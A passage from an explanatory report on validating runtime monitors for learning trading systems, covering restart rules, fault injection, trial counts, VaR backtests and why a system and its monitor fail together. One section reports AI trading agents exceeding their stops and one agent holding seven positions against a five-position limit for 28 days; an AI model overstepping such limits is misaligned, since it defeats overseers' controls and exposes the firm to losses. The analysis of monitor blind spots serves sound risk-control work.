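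A monitor can also switch on and off rapidly, which engineers call chatter. If a health signal stays near its threshold, the monitor may sell half of the $100 million position and let the learner buy it back five times in a week. By the square-root rule, that costs about $2.2 million even in a calm market, more than three times the cost of selling everything once. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter mainly with hard switches between two controllers, whereas *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats it as a weakness of safety filters and presents Simplex as an alternative. In either design, a stricter threshold for restoring the position than for intervening helps reduce chatter. For example, the monitor might intervene when execution costs exceed the forecast by 0.10%, but restore full size only after the excess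 has stayed below 0.03% for several days.

### Rules for restarting

An unlatched system returns control to the main controller as soon as the alarm condition clears. A latched one waits for a separate release condition, such as a person's approval. An unlatched monitor is dangerous with a stopped learner, which sends no orders, so its order rate looks harmless at once. The monitor would then restart it into the same fault. A firm should latch every full stop and release it only under rules such as these:

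1. Someone from the risk function identifies the cause and approves the restart, as described earlier.
2. Before the learner sends any orders, staff check its record of positions and open orders against those of the broker and the exchange.
3. The firm restores a version from before the fault and removes the data that caused it. Otherwise the learner may learn the same error again. It should also exclude prices affected by its own emergency sale. *The "double" square-root law* finds that the effect of an order on the price fades with the inverse square root of time, so half of the effect that remains after one hour is still there after four. A learner could mistake this gradual recovery for a signal to buy.
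4. The learner runs for a fixed period without sending orders, alongside its frozen copy. One good day, which is enough for a short-term version of Kaminski and Lo's re-entry rule, is much too little evidence that a learner has recovered.
5. Trading resumes at perhaps a tenth of normal size and grows in steps, while staff check execution costs on the first small orders.
6. The monitor starts with a higher level of suspicion. A CUSUM chart can begin at half its threshold instead of at zero, which shortens the delay if the fault is still there.
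7. A second stop for the same reason within a month sends the learner back to the validators. Without this rule, a firm can keep restarting a learner that loses a little more each time.

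## How a monitor is validated

A firm that relies on a monitor is claiming that the monitor detects the failures its designers had in mind, seldom raises a false alarm, acts before the loss becomes too large, and leaves the firm better off than if the monitor had done nothing. Some of these claims can be true when others are false. Knight Capital's monitor showed the position building up but could not stop an order. Even a fast, accurate monitor can add to the loss by selling at a bad time.

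Validators therefore need several kinds of test. They cannot multiply the results to get an overall probability of success, because a single condition can cause several parts of the system to fail at once.

| Method | What the firm does | What it tests best |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Creates a fault on purpose in a test copy of the system | Detection |
| Historical replay | Runs the learner and the monitor on recorded market data | False alarms, and detection in past crises |
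| Market simulation | Lets them trade in an artificial market where orders move prices | Whether acting reduces the loss |
| Shadow running | Gives the monitor live data but no power to act | False alarms |
| Live drills | Triggers the real controls on purpose | Speed |

### What each method leaves out

In fault injection, validators cause the faults themselves, so they know exactly what went wrong and when. They might freeze a price feed, send every order twice, or mix random numbers into the learner's forecasts until they are worthless. The last test is important because a learner's forecasts can decay without any software fault. But validators can inject only the faults they think of. Before Citigroup's accident, few would have tested what happens when the software replaces a missing price with −1.

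Replay uses real prices, with their jumps and clusters, but those prices do not react to the orders. If the monitor sells the $100 million position from the previous section in a stressed market, and the recorded price then falls another 3%, the replay shows a saving of $3 million. By the square-root rule, the sale itself would have cost about $3.8 million, so the firm would have been better off holding the position.

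If an adaptive trading system trained on the months in the replay, its forecasts for them will look excellent and the monitor will have nothing to detect. Validators therefore have to replay a version that trained only on earlier data. They should also reserve some crises for testing instead of using them all to set the monitor's thresholds, since a threshold tuned on the crash of March 2020 will catch that crash.

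In a market simulation, other programs trade with the learner, so a forced sale pushes the price down. Validators can run the same fault with the monitor on and off, and the difference in losses estimates how much the monitor saves. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how realistically the artificial traders behave. Validators can test this in part by checking whether a large sale in the simulator costs roughly what the square-root rule predicts. A simulator that passes may still have more buyers during a panic than a real market would.

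Shadow running exposes a monitor to realistic data and delays but few real failures. After the first alarm, its record also no longer shows what would have happened if the monitor had the power to act, because the monitor would have stopped the learner and changed what followed.

A live drill measures the time from the alarm to the exchange's confirmation that the last order is gone, including any human response time. Firms will prefer to hold drills in quiet hours with small orders, which proves little about a day when message queues are full. EU rules partly fill this gap by requiring firms to check that their trading systems can handle twice the peak message and trading volumes of the previous six months, as ESMA explains. That test should include the monitor, since Knight's monitor fell behind when volume was high.

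### How many trials are enough

Suppose a firm wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that its monitor misses fewer than one failure in 1,000. If the true miss rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of n trials without a miss would be:

0.999ⁿ

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's miss rate is below 0.1%, a firm needs about 3,000 independent trials without a miss. If the miss rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no misses in n trials would be 0.999^n, which drops below 5% at n = 2,995. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a miss support a claim that the miss rate is below 3/n. If the monitor misses once, the firm needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the 0.1% claim, or it can fix the fault and start counting again from zero.

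The same rule applies to false alarms, with years in place of trials. If the monitor runs in shadow for one year without a false alarm, the firm can conclude with 95% confidence only that it raises fewer than three a year on average. To show that it raises fewer than one every ten years, the firm would need 30 years without a false alarm.

Testing how quickly a monitor stops trading takes relatively few trials. If a firm runs 59 drills, it can be 95% confident that at least 95% of stops under the same conditions will be no slower than the slowest drill, because the chance that all 59 drills fall among the fastest 95% of stops is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

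These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble the failures the monitor will meet. Three thousand runs of the same loop at slightly different speeds are closer to one independent trial than to 3,000. If one real failure in ten is of a type the validators never tested, the monitor could miss up to 10% of real failures even after 3,000 clean trials.

Monitors are hardest to test on slow failures. The CUSUM chart described earlier takes 612 trading days on average to detect that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 has stopped working. Testing it on 3,000 such failures would require about 7,300 years of market data. Validators have to simulate most of those years, so their result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

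### Backtesting a value-at-risk forecast

Many firms limit a strategy's value at risk (VaR), the loss it should have only a small, specified probability of exceeding over a given period. If the one-day 99% VaR is $1 million, the strategy should lose more than that on about one day in 100. When the VaR forecast is too low, an adaptive system can stay within its limit while taking more risk than the firm agreed to. Validators therefore backtest the forecast by counting exceptions, the days on which the loss exceeded it.

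The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, introduced a "traffic-light" test in 1996. It covers 250 trading days, about a year. Up to four exceptions put the bank's model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. Outside the green zone, the bank generally has to hold more capital. If exceptions occur independently, the probabilities are:

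| Zone | Correct 99% model | Model that is really 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Green (0–4 exceptions) | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Yellow (5–9) | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| Red (10 or more) | 0.03% | 3.0% |

A correct model has about an 11% chance of leaving the green zone, while a model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should still has a 44% chance of staying in it.

The economist Paul Kupiec proposed a more formal test in 1995. It compares how likely the observed count is under the promised exception rate, p, with how likely it is under the rate that actually occurred. With x exceptions in n days:

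LR = −2 × ln[ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ pˣ / ((1 − x/n)ⁿ⁻ˣ (x/n)ˣ) ]

At the usual 5% level, the test rejects the model if LR is above 3.84. Over 250 days, a model claiming 99% coverage passes with one to six exceptions. It fails with seven, which give an LR of 5.5, and also with none, because the forecast may be too cautious. A correct model has about an 8% chance of a year without exceptions, so the test rejects correct models about 9.5% of the time rather than 5%. A model whose true coverage is only 98% passes about three times in four.

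More data would make the test more reliable. Over 1,000 trading days, a rule that rejects any model with 16 or more exceptions would wrongly reject a correct 99% model about 5% of the time and fail to reject one with only 98% coverage about 15% of the time. But collecting that much data takes about four years, and a learner that updates daily will have had about 1,000 versions by then. Validators can instead run the current version on the past four years of data, but this has the weaknesses of replay.

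Both tests use only the number of exceptions, so five in one week count the same as five spread over the year, although a cluster suggests that the forecast adjusts too slowly when volatility rises. In 1998, the economist Peter Christoffersen published a test for clustering.

### Merrill Lynch: limits too high to matter

A limit that blocks every order above it can still be too high to be useful. The American broker Merrill Lynch had a limit of 5 million shares per order on a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). If validators had tested that limit with an order for 6 million shares, it would have passed by blocking the order, but it would still have let through a mistaken order for 1 million shares, nearly 13 days' trading.

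Other Merrill strategies had limits as high as 25 million shares, which the firm cut to 50,000 after the SEC's investigation began. *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a summary of the order on the law blog SEC Actions, adds that most orders from the business that traded shares for institutions also faced a hard block at $250 million.

The SEC found that Merrill caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. Erroneous orders sent shares of Anadarko Petroleum and Qualys down 99%, though they recovered within seconds, and another order moved Google's share price by nearly 3% in less than a second. Merrill paid $12.5 million, at the time the largest penalty under the market access rule, without admitting or denying the findings. Stock exchanges reached similar conclusions, and Markets Media quotes their finding that Merrill's limits were too high to work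 without additional controls and that, when the rule took effect in July 2011, some desks had no check on whether an order's price was reasonable.

Nothing in the SEC's account suggests that the software could learn. If a system does learn, a sensible limit can become too loose without anyone changing it. For example, if the system shifts towards rarely traded shares, an order of 50,000 shares may go from a tiny part of a day's volume to most of it (63% in the stock that traded 79,000 shares a day). A limit set as a percentage of normal daily volume would adjust for this.

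ESMA expects firms to document how they calibrate their limits and to justify the method with quantitative data. Firms should consider each instrument's liquidity and volatility, and whether the trading signals come from "non-deterministic" technology, which can respond differently to the same inputs.

ESMA expects firms to count how often each limit fires, but these counts are hard to interpret by themselves. A limit that never fired last year may be well placed or far too high. The firm can tell which if it also records how close its largest orders came to the limit. In Merrill's case, an order for a whole day's volume would have used only 1.6% of the 5 million shares allowed.

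ESMA also considers it good practice, where feasible, to measure the market impact of orders during the day and adjust the limits accordingly. Validators must then test both the limits and the rule that adjusts them. If the rule raises the limits when trading volume rises, an algorithm stuck in a loop, like Knight's, could raise its own limits by generating trading volume itself.

### What supervisors expect and find

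ESMA expects firms to test their pre-trade controls before using them, and again after any major change to the algorithm that contains them. Firms should also retest after an incident that casts doubt on a control, or after a major change in market conditions. ESMA considers it good practice to retest after every recalibration and then watch how the new settings perform.

In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, and concluded that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Their testing was less even, with some firms simulating especially turbulent periods and adding new ones soon after they occurred, while others used simulations that were too simple or covered too few market conditions. Firms that bought their algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations.

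The FCA praised firms that began with small pilot trades in the live market and examined them closely. Many firms treated an existing algorithm as new when they moved it to another market. Some had a process for finding changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial. Such a process would be especially useful for an algorithm that learns.

The FCA based its conclusions on meetings and on the firms' self-assessments, validation reports and data. It does not describe running its own tests, so its finding that the controls were adequate is weaker evidence than results from fault-injection tests would be. It gives few exact numbers and does not discuss machine learning. ESMA's findings from 2024 were less favourable, but they covered a wider range of firms across the EU, so the two sets of findings do not necessarily conflict.

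### When retraining invalidates the validation

Validators test a monitor on one version of the learner, so their results can go out of date when the learner changes. How quickly this happens depends on the control. A hard cap on order value works whatever the learner has learned, and a kill-function drill remains informative as long as the software and connections stay the same. Test results for thresholds based on the learner's normal behaviour go out of date much sooner.

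A learner might send ten orders a minute on average, with an alarm that triggers at 30. If orders arrive independently and the exchange is open for eight and a half hours a day, this threshold gives about one false alarm in 31 years. If retraining doubles the learner's average rate to 20, the same threshold gives about eleven false alarms a day.

The firm will notice eleven false alarms a day, but it may not notice if retraining halves the normal order rate from ten orders a minute to five. Before retraining, a fault that tripled the order rate set off the alarm in about two minutes on average. After retraining, the same fault raises the rate to only 15 a minute, and the alarm takes nearly five trading days.

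A firm that retrains its learner once a month can replay recent history with each new version, reset the monitor's thresholds and repeat the injected faults before the new version trades. Daily updates make this harder. If the firm spreads 3,000 fault trials over the 250 versions it produces in a year, each version gets 12. If the monitor catches all 12 faults, the firm can conclude only that the miss rate for that version is below 22%.

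Combining trials from different versions is justified only if the monitor works about equally well on all of them. The validators can check this by testing versions at the edges of the approved range, such as those with the highest and lowest order rates and the largest and smallest positions. If the learner moves outside the range they tested, they should treat the validation as expired. Even within that range, the monitor may fail on a combination they did not test.

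### What the American guidance covers

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, issued 17 April 2026) lets the timing of validation vary with the "frequency and scope of model changes", but it sets no threshold for a learner or its monitor.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but applies the guidance's principles to other AI models. A neural network that forecasts prices and retrains every month is therefore covered if it counts as a model under the guidance. The guidance does not define "agentic", so it is unclear whether a reinforcement-learning agent that executes orders is covered.

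Despite the exclusion, banks still need controls for generative and agentic AI. The footnote directs them to their general risk-management and governance practices, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads it the same way. The agencies also planned to request public comments on banks' use of AI. On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

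Part of the monitor may also fall outside the guidance. The Federal Reserve defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. A VaR forecast fits this definition, and a CUSUM chart probably does. A fixed cap of 1,000 shares probably does not, because the definition excludes deterministic rules that don't use such theories. Merrill's limits show that a firm still needs to validate simple caps.

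In urgent cases, the guidance allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete, with safeguards such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. If the learner and its monitor are both new, closer monitoring is a poor reason to let the learner trade, because the monitor is also untested.

The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

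### A control layer over four trading agents

*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, October 2026) gives one of the few detailed records of automated limits on AI trading agents. It analyses 2,627 positions that four agents closed between 12 February and 27 August. The authors work for Hygentra AI, which built the agents, sells agentic trading services and paid for the research.

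Each agent was an AI model with a prompt that set out its strategy and risk rules. The model chose the asset, direction, stop and target for each position, and a separate engine executed the trades. The positions were mostly in cryptocurrencies, and 82% were simulated at live prices. The other 483 involved real orders on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange, from 21 July. Hygentra did not update the models' weights while they traded, but the agents could look up their earlier trades and results, so they were adaptive only in that their own record could influence what they did next.

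The main finding is that 97.5% of the agents' gross losses, measured by money rather than by number of trades, fell within their declared stops. If a position with a 1% stop loses 2%, half of that loss still counts as inside the stop. Counted by trade, 11.4% of the busiest agent's losing positions and 12.5% of the most profitable agent's exceeded the stop by more than 0.05 percentage points. Most of the excesses were small, and only 1.5% of all losses were more than one and a half times the declared stop.

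The simulation probably improved the monitor's results, because a simulator can close a position near its stop when a real market would have jumped past it or had too few buyers. A separate figure for the 483 positions with real orders would be much better evidence, but Naja and colleagues do not give one.

The agents were also supposed to hold no more than five positions at once, and they complied in 23 of 24 runs. In the other run, the agent that became the most profitable reached seven positions and stayed above five for 28 days, from 19 February to 18 March. A working hard block would have rejected the sixth position, and a working alarm would have gone off the day it was opened. Naja and colleagues do not explain why neither happened. Even if the runs were independent, one breach in 24 would be compatible with a true breach rate of up to 18%.

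From 13 to 25 August, the engine could not execute stops or targets because Hygentra had disabled them during a system migration. Bitcoin rose by more than 7% on two days in that period. Other processes closed 30 positions. When the engine resumed, it recorded stale stops at their declared levels. If the market had already moved past those levels, the records understate the losses.

Naja and colleagues also report that no agent took more risk after a loss. They measured risk by the distance from the entry price to the stop, which did not widen after losses. But this measure leaves out the size of the position, which is missing from about 89% of the records, so an agent could have doubled its bets after every loss without affecting the measure.

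The study is good evidence that an outsider can check many of an agent's rules from a complete trading log, and Hygentra deserves credit for publishing the data and the breaches. It is weak evidence that the controls would hold in live trading, and it does not show whether they reduced losses. Agents traded without working stops during the August outage, but the study has no comparison group that traded with working stops over the same days. Perfect stops would have improved the worst agent's average result only from −0.043% to −0.023% per trade. Hygentra could test the controls directly by running the same agents in simulation with and without stops, and by injecting a sixth position to see whether the engine rejects it.

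## Why two checks can fail together

Validation gives a firm an error rate for the learner and a miss rate for the monitor. Multiplying them gives the rate at which both fail only if the learner's errors are no more common on days when the monitor would miss them than on other days. If so, a learner that makes a serious error on one day in 200 and a monitor that misses one error in 200 would fail together on one day in 40,000, or about once in 160 years of trading.

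### What counts as a shared blind spot

A shared blind spot is a condition of the market and the two systems in which the learner makes an error and the monitor, for a related reason, fails to detect it. For example, if a firm builds both systems on data from calm years, then in a crisis the learner's forecasts will be wrong, and so will the monitor's estimate of how large a normal error is.

Two unrelated failures that happen at the same time can look like failures with a shared cause. Suppose a bad update spoils the learner's forecasts on the same morning that a technician forgets to switch the monitor's alerts back on. The two mistakes are independent, so the probability of both happening is the product of their separate probabilities, and making either system more reliable reduces the risk.

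One breakdown can also disable both systems. A failed network link might cut the learner off from new prices and the monitor off from the order gateway. The firm can install a second link, or have the gateway reject all orders once the monitor's regular signal stops arriving. With a shared blind spot, that signal keeps arriving because both programs still run and report no problems. A price feed that stops sending prices is a breakdown, but one that sends plausible wrong prices creates a shared blind spot if both systems rely on it.

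### How difficult conditions cause joint failures

The theory comes from software engineering. In the late 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the answer most of the programs give. They hoped that programs written independently would also fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs written by separate teams need not fail independently, even if the teams never communicate. The argument for two programs has four steps.

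1. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that teams might write for the task that would fail in condition x. This is the difficulty of x.
2. Pick two of these programs at random, independently of each other. In condition x, the probability that both fail is θ(x)².
3. Average over all conditions, weighted by how often each occurs. The probability that both programs fail is the mean of θ².
4. The mean of a square always equals the square of the mean plus the variance.

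P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, the probability that both programs fail would be the first term alone. Since a variance cannot be negative, two such programs on average fail together at least that often. They match that probability only if all conditions are equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

Two checks that fail together are like two coins that both land tails. Suppose two coins are always tossed under the same conditions. Each lands tails 40% of the time in one set of conditions and 60% of the time in another, and the two sets are equally common. Each coin then lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, although neither coin affects the other.

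Suppose a learner and its monitor each fail with probability 0.001 in 99% of conditions and 0.5 in the other 1%. The monitor fails when it misses an error that the learner makes.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of each system | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 | 0.599% |
| Joint failure rate if independent | 0.00599² | 0.0036% |
| True joint failure rate | 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² | 0.2501% |

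The difference between the last two rows is the variance of difficulty, and it makes joint failures about 70 times more common than independence predicts. If each trading day is a new condition drawn at random, the firm would expect a joint failure once in 110 years if it assumed independence, but would have one about every 19 months.

When the learner fails, the monitor misses the error about 42% of the time (0.2501 / 0.599), although its overall miss rate is only 0.6%. The rate is higher because about five in six of the learner's failures happen in the difficult 1% of conditions, where the monitor is no better than a coin toss.

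A firm can easily improve such a monitor without making joint failures less likely. If engineers eliminate every miss in ordinary conditions, the monitor's overall miss rate falls from 0.6% to 0.5%, but the joint failure rate stays at 0.25%. Halving the miss rate in difficult conditions would halve the joint rate. Validators who test only in ordinary conditions would measure a miss rate of 0.1% and find no problem.

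Adding programs to a majority vote reduces failures less than it would if the programs failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that each fail 0.02% of the time on average, where no condition makes more than a tenth of them fail. If failures were independent, five programs would bring the vote's failure rate below one in a billion, but in their model it takes seventeen. If a condition instead made most programs fail, adding more would make the vote more likely to be wrong under that condition. They assumed these variations in failure rate across conditions for illustration, because nobody had measured any.

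The formula also gives an average over many possible pairs of programs, so a particular pair can differ from it. For example, two programs that fail in entirely different conditions will never fail together. The formula assumes that each condition is equally difficult for both systems, which may be too pessimistic for a learner and a monitor that do different jobs.

### Building the two systems differently on purpose

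Littlewood and Miller (1989) dropped that assumption. They studied forced diversity, in which developers deliberately use different methods for each version. Each system then has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and its own average failure rate, pA or pB:

P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if conditions that are difficult for one system tend to be difficult for the other, and zero if there is no such tendency. If conditions that are difficult for one tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and both systems fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood reached the same conclusion with a model of hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, though he described it as a theoretical possibility.

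In the worked example, each system can keep its 1% of difficult conditions while the overlap between them changes:

| Share of the difficult conditions that overlap | Joint failure rate | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.25% | 70 times higher |
| One tenth | 0.026% | 7 times higher |
| None | 0.0011% | Less than a third as high |

Removing nine tenths of the overlap between the two checks makes joint failures almost ten times rarer, but they are still seven times more common than a firm would calculate by multiplying the checks' individual failure rates.

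In practice, a firm can't calculate the covariance because it doesn't know the difficulty functions. It can only choose different data, methods and people for the monitor and hope that the failures differ too. Littlewood and Miller give this hope some support by showing that different design decisions are likely to lead to different behaviour.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. For instance, if a firm tunes its learner and its monitor on the same ten historical crises, both may handle those ten well, and their remaining failures will tend to be in crises the firm left out.

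### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in January 1986. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar echoes and computed 241 yes-or-no results to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another.

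Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for every program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, the worst failed in just under 1% of cases, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If programs with these rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.5, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

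Some pairs failed together far more often than the total suggests. One Virginia program failed in 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed in all of those, out of 936 failures of its own. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together. Another Irvine program failed 260 times, but never in the same case as any Virginia program.

The students had made similar mistakes without copying. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these cases. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when a computer rounds the numbers. About half the faults involved two or more programs.

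### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

One objection was that the students had worked casually and tested too little, so a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. The reply was that the programs had failed less often than those in UCLA's own experiments, at least where UCLA had published failure rates. The 200 tests were in addition to the students' own testing, and no experiment had shown that a better process prevents joint failures.

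The critics also said that the task was too small to allow much diversity, and that their larger experiment had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that both tasks were small by industrial standards, and that UCLA's 64-page specification had determined much of the design, leaving less room for diversity. More importantly, UCLA had counted faults without testing whether failures were independent, and two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input.

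Another critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the programs make the same error, so failures with different outputs should not count. The reply was that a system has also failed if it produces no answer when one is needed. This argument is convincing for an interceptor but less so for a trading firm, which can stop sending orders when two programs disagree. Some of the 1,255 joint failures might have shown up as disagreements.

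Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, but they could cite a replication. A NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. According to the abstract of *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, redundancy in software is only as effective as its design faults are independent.

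In the 1986 experiment, a majority vote among three separate programs still failed much less often than a single program, 0.004% of the time on average, or about 18 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been roughly 0.0001%. The experiment therefore supports having a second check, but not estimating how often the check and the system it checks fail together by multiplying their failure rates.

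These were small student programs for a single task, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. The result has become relevant again because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes how this has led people to experiment with N-version programming.

Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that systems fail independently when the software must almost never fail. Trading systems have less demanding targets, but a firm testing its own two systems would still need about 84,000 independent trials without a joint failure to support the 0.0036% in the worked example.

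### The beta factor

Safety engineers often avoid the problem of difficulty functions by using a single number. The beta-factor model, which the nuclear industry developed in the 1970s, assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures also disables its duplicate. If each component fails with probability p:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 0.6% and β at 10%, the joint failure rate is 0.063%, about 17 times the rate if the two components failed independently. Nearly all of that rate comes from the first term, so making both components ten times more reliable reduces joint failures only about tenfold, instead of a hundredfold.

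Engineers commonly use β values of roughly 1% to 10% for hardware, based on checklists of factors such as how far apart the components are and how much their designs differ. Those values may be much too low for a learner and its monitor. Matching the joint failure rate in the worked example requires a β of about 42%, so assuming 10% would underestimate that rate by a factor of four.

The model also treats all conditions alike. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one correlation figure could describe joint errors, because the probability of such errors likely varies with the input. In the example, the monitor misses 0.1% of the learner's errors in ordinary conditions and 50% in difficult ones, so a β of 42% is accurate only as an average across the two. β also combines shared blind spots with breakdowns such as a lost network link, though the two need different remedies.

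Still, the beta factor helps guard against optimistic estimates. Anyone who multiplies two checks' failure rates to estimate how often both fail is assuming that β is zero, and should justify that assumption.

### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying probabilities is justified. The case comes from work on the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it is free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no design faults.

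They call such a system "possibly perfect". A perfect monitor would never miss a critical failure, however long it ran. The argument goes like this:

1. The pair fails only if the complex system fails and the monitor misses it.
2. A perfect monitor misses nothing, so this can happen only if the monitor is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect monitor misses every failure of the complex system.
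4. Whether the monitor is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, which does not vary with market conditions or the time of day. A failure of the complex system therefore says nothing about it, and the two probabilities multiply.

P(both fail) ≤ P(complex system fails) × P(monitor is imperfect)

The firm can calculate an upper limit on the joint failure rate by multiplying the learner's failure rate by the probability that the monitor has any relevant fault, but it can't use the monitor's failure rate in place of that probability. If the learner fails 0.6% of the time and the monitor is a simple rule with a 5% chance of containing a fault, the joint failure rate is at most 0.03%. This limit is one-eighth of the joint rate in the worked example, even though 5% is a much larger number than a miss rate of 0.6%.

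A rule that rejects any order above €1 million takes a few lines of code, which engineers can test thoroughly or even prove correct. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a well-verified monitor could have a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, but they admit that nobody has experience in assessing such numbers. Multiplying this probability by the learner's failure rate gives an upper bound on the probability that both fail together. If the monitor is a second learned model, nobody could credibly claim that it never misses a failure, so its probability of imperfection is close to 1 and the bound is roughly the learner's own failure rate. The second model may still catch many failures, but the firm has to show this some other way.

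The proof treats both probabilities as known, but people have to estimate them, and one misunderstanding of the requirements could make both estimates too low. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, C, for faults common to both systems. With C at 1 in 100,000, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of imperfection, the total is about 2 in 100,000, and half of that comes from C. No improvement to either system can bring the total below C. Littlewood and Rushby add a similar term for shared equipment such as sensors, so a simple rule that reads the learner's price feed cannot get the full benefit of the bound.

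Later work by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relaxes the requirement of perfection to "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so small that no failure is likely in the lifetime of a fleet of systems.

A more serious problem for trading is that perfection depends on the conditions the software runs in. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, defines perfection as never failing "in a specific operating environment", but market conditions change. A rule that assumes positive prices could work for decades and then fail when a price turns negative, as the price of US oil futures did in April 2020.

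### What simple rules miss

The main objection to simple monitors is that they check simple properties. A flawless cap on order size will not stop a learner from trading normal amounts on worthless forecasts. Littlewood and Rushby accept this, and point out that a near-perfect monitor has little value if the property it checks is a poor sign of the real danger.

On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as proof of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified and triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover.

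A simple calculation shows that the objection is strong. If simple rules cover 60% of a learner's failures and have a 1% chance of containing a fault, they miss up to 40.6% of all failures, which is hardly better than the 42% that the monitor in the worked example missed.

Simple rules tend to cover the fast, expensive failures, and a statistical or learned monitor has time to find the slower ones, so a firm should use both. If the second monitor catches 58% of what the rules miss, the combined miss rate falls to about 17%. The true rate is probably higher, because failures subtle enough to get past the rules are likely to be hard for the second monitor to catch too.

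The more complex monitor should not be able to suppress the simple one's warnings. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer was giving correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel-control computers had failed, and the system still rated one of them as healthy. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably set it up this way to avoid false alarms. A trading firm can avoid the same mistake by letting each monitor stop new orders by itself, but it will then have to tolerate false alarms from both.

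## Where shared blind spots come from in trading

A firm can look for reasons why its learner and its monitor might fail under the same conditions, but it cannot directly measure how much those conditions overlap. The two systems may read the same data, come from the same people or code, train on the same history, or optimize for the same objective. Each cause has a remedy that reduces the overlap without removing it.

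### Shared data: the crypto crash of 10 October 2025

When a trading system and its monitor share a price feed, a plausible but wrong price can hide a bad trade from the monitor. It can also make the monitor close a good position, because the wrong price produces the same reading as a real loss.

Crypto exchanges use automated risk engines to monitor their customers' accounts. Many customers trade perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date, and deposit only a fraction of the position's value as collateral. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who deposits $1,000 and buys $10,000 worth of futures. A 10% fall in the price would use up the deposit, so the risk engine closes the position slightly earlier, at a fall of perhaps 9%. This forced closing is called a liquidation, and its timing depends on the price the engine uses.

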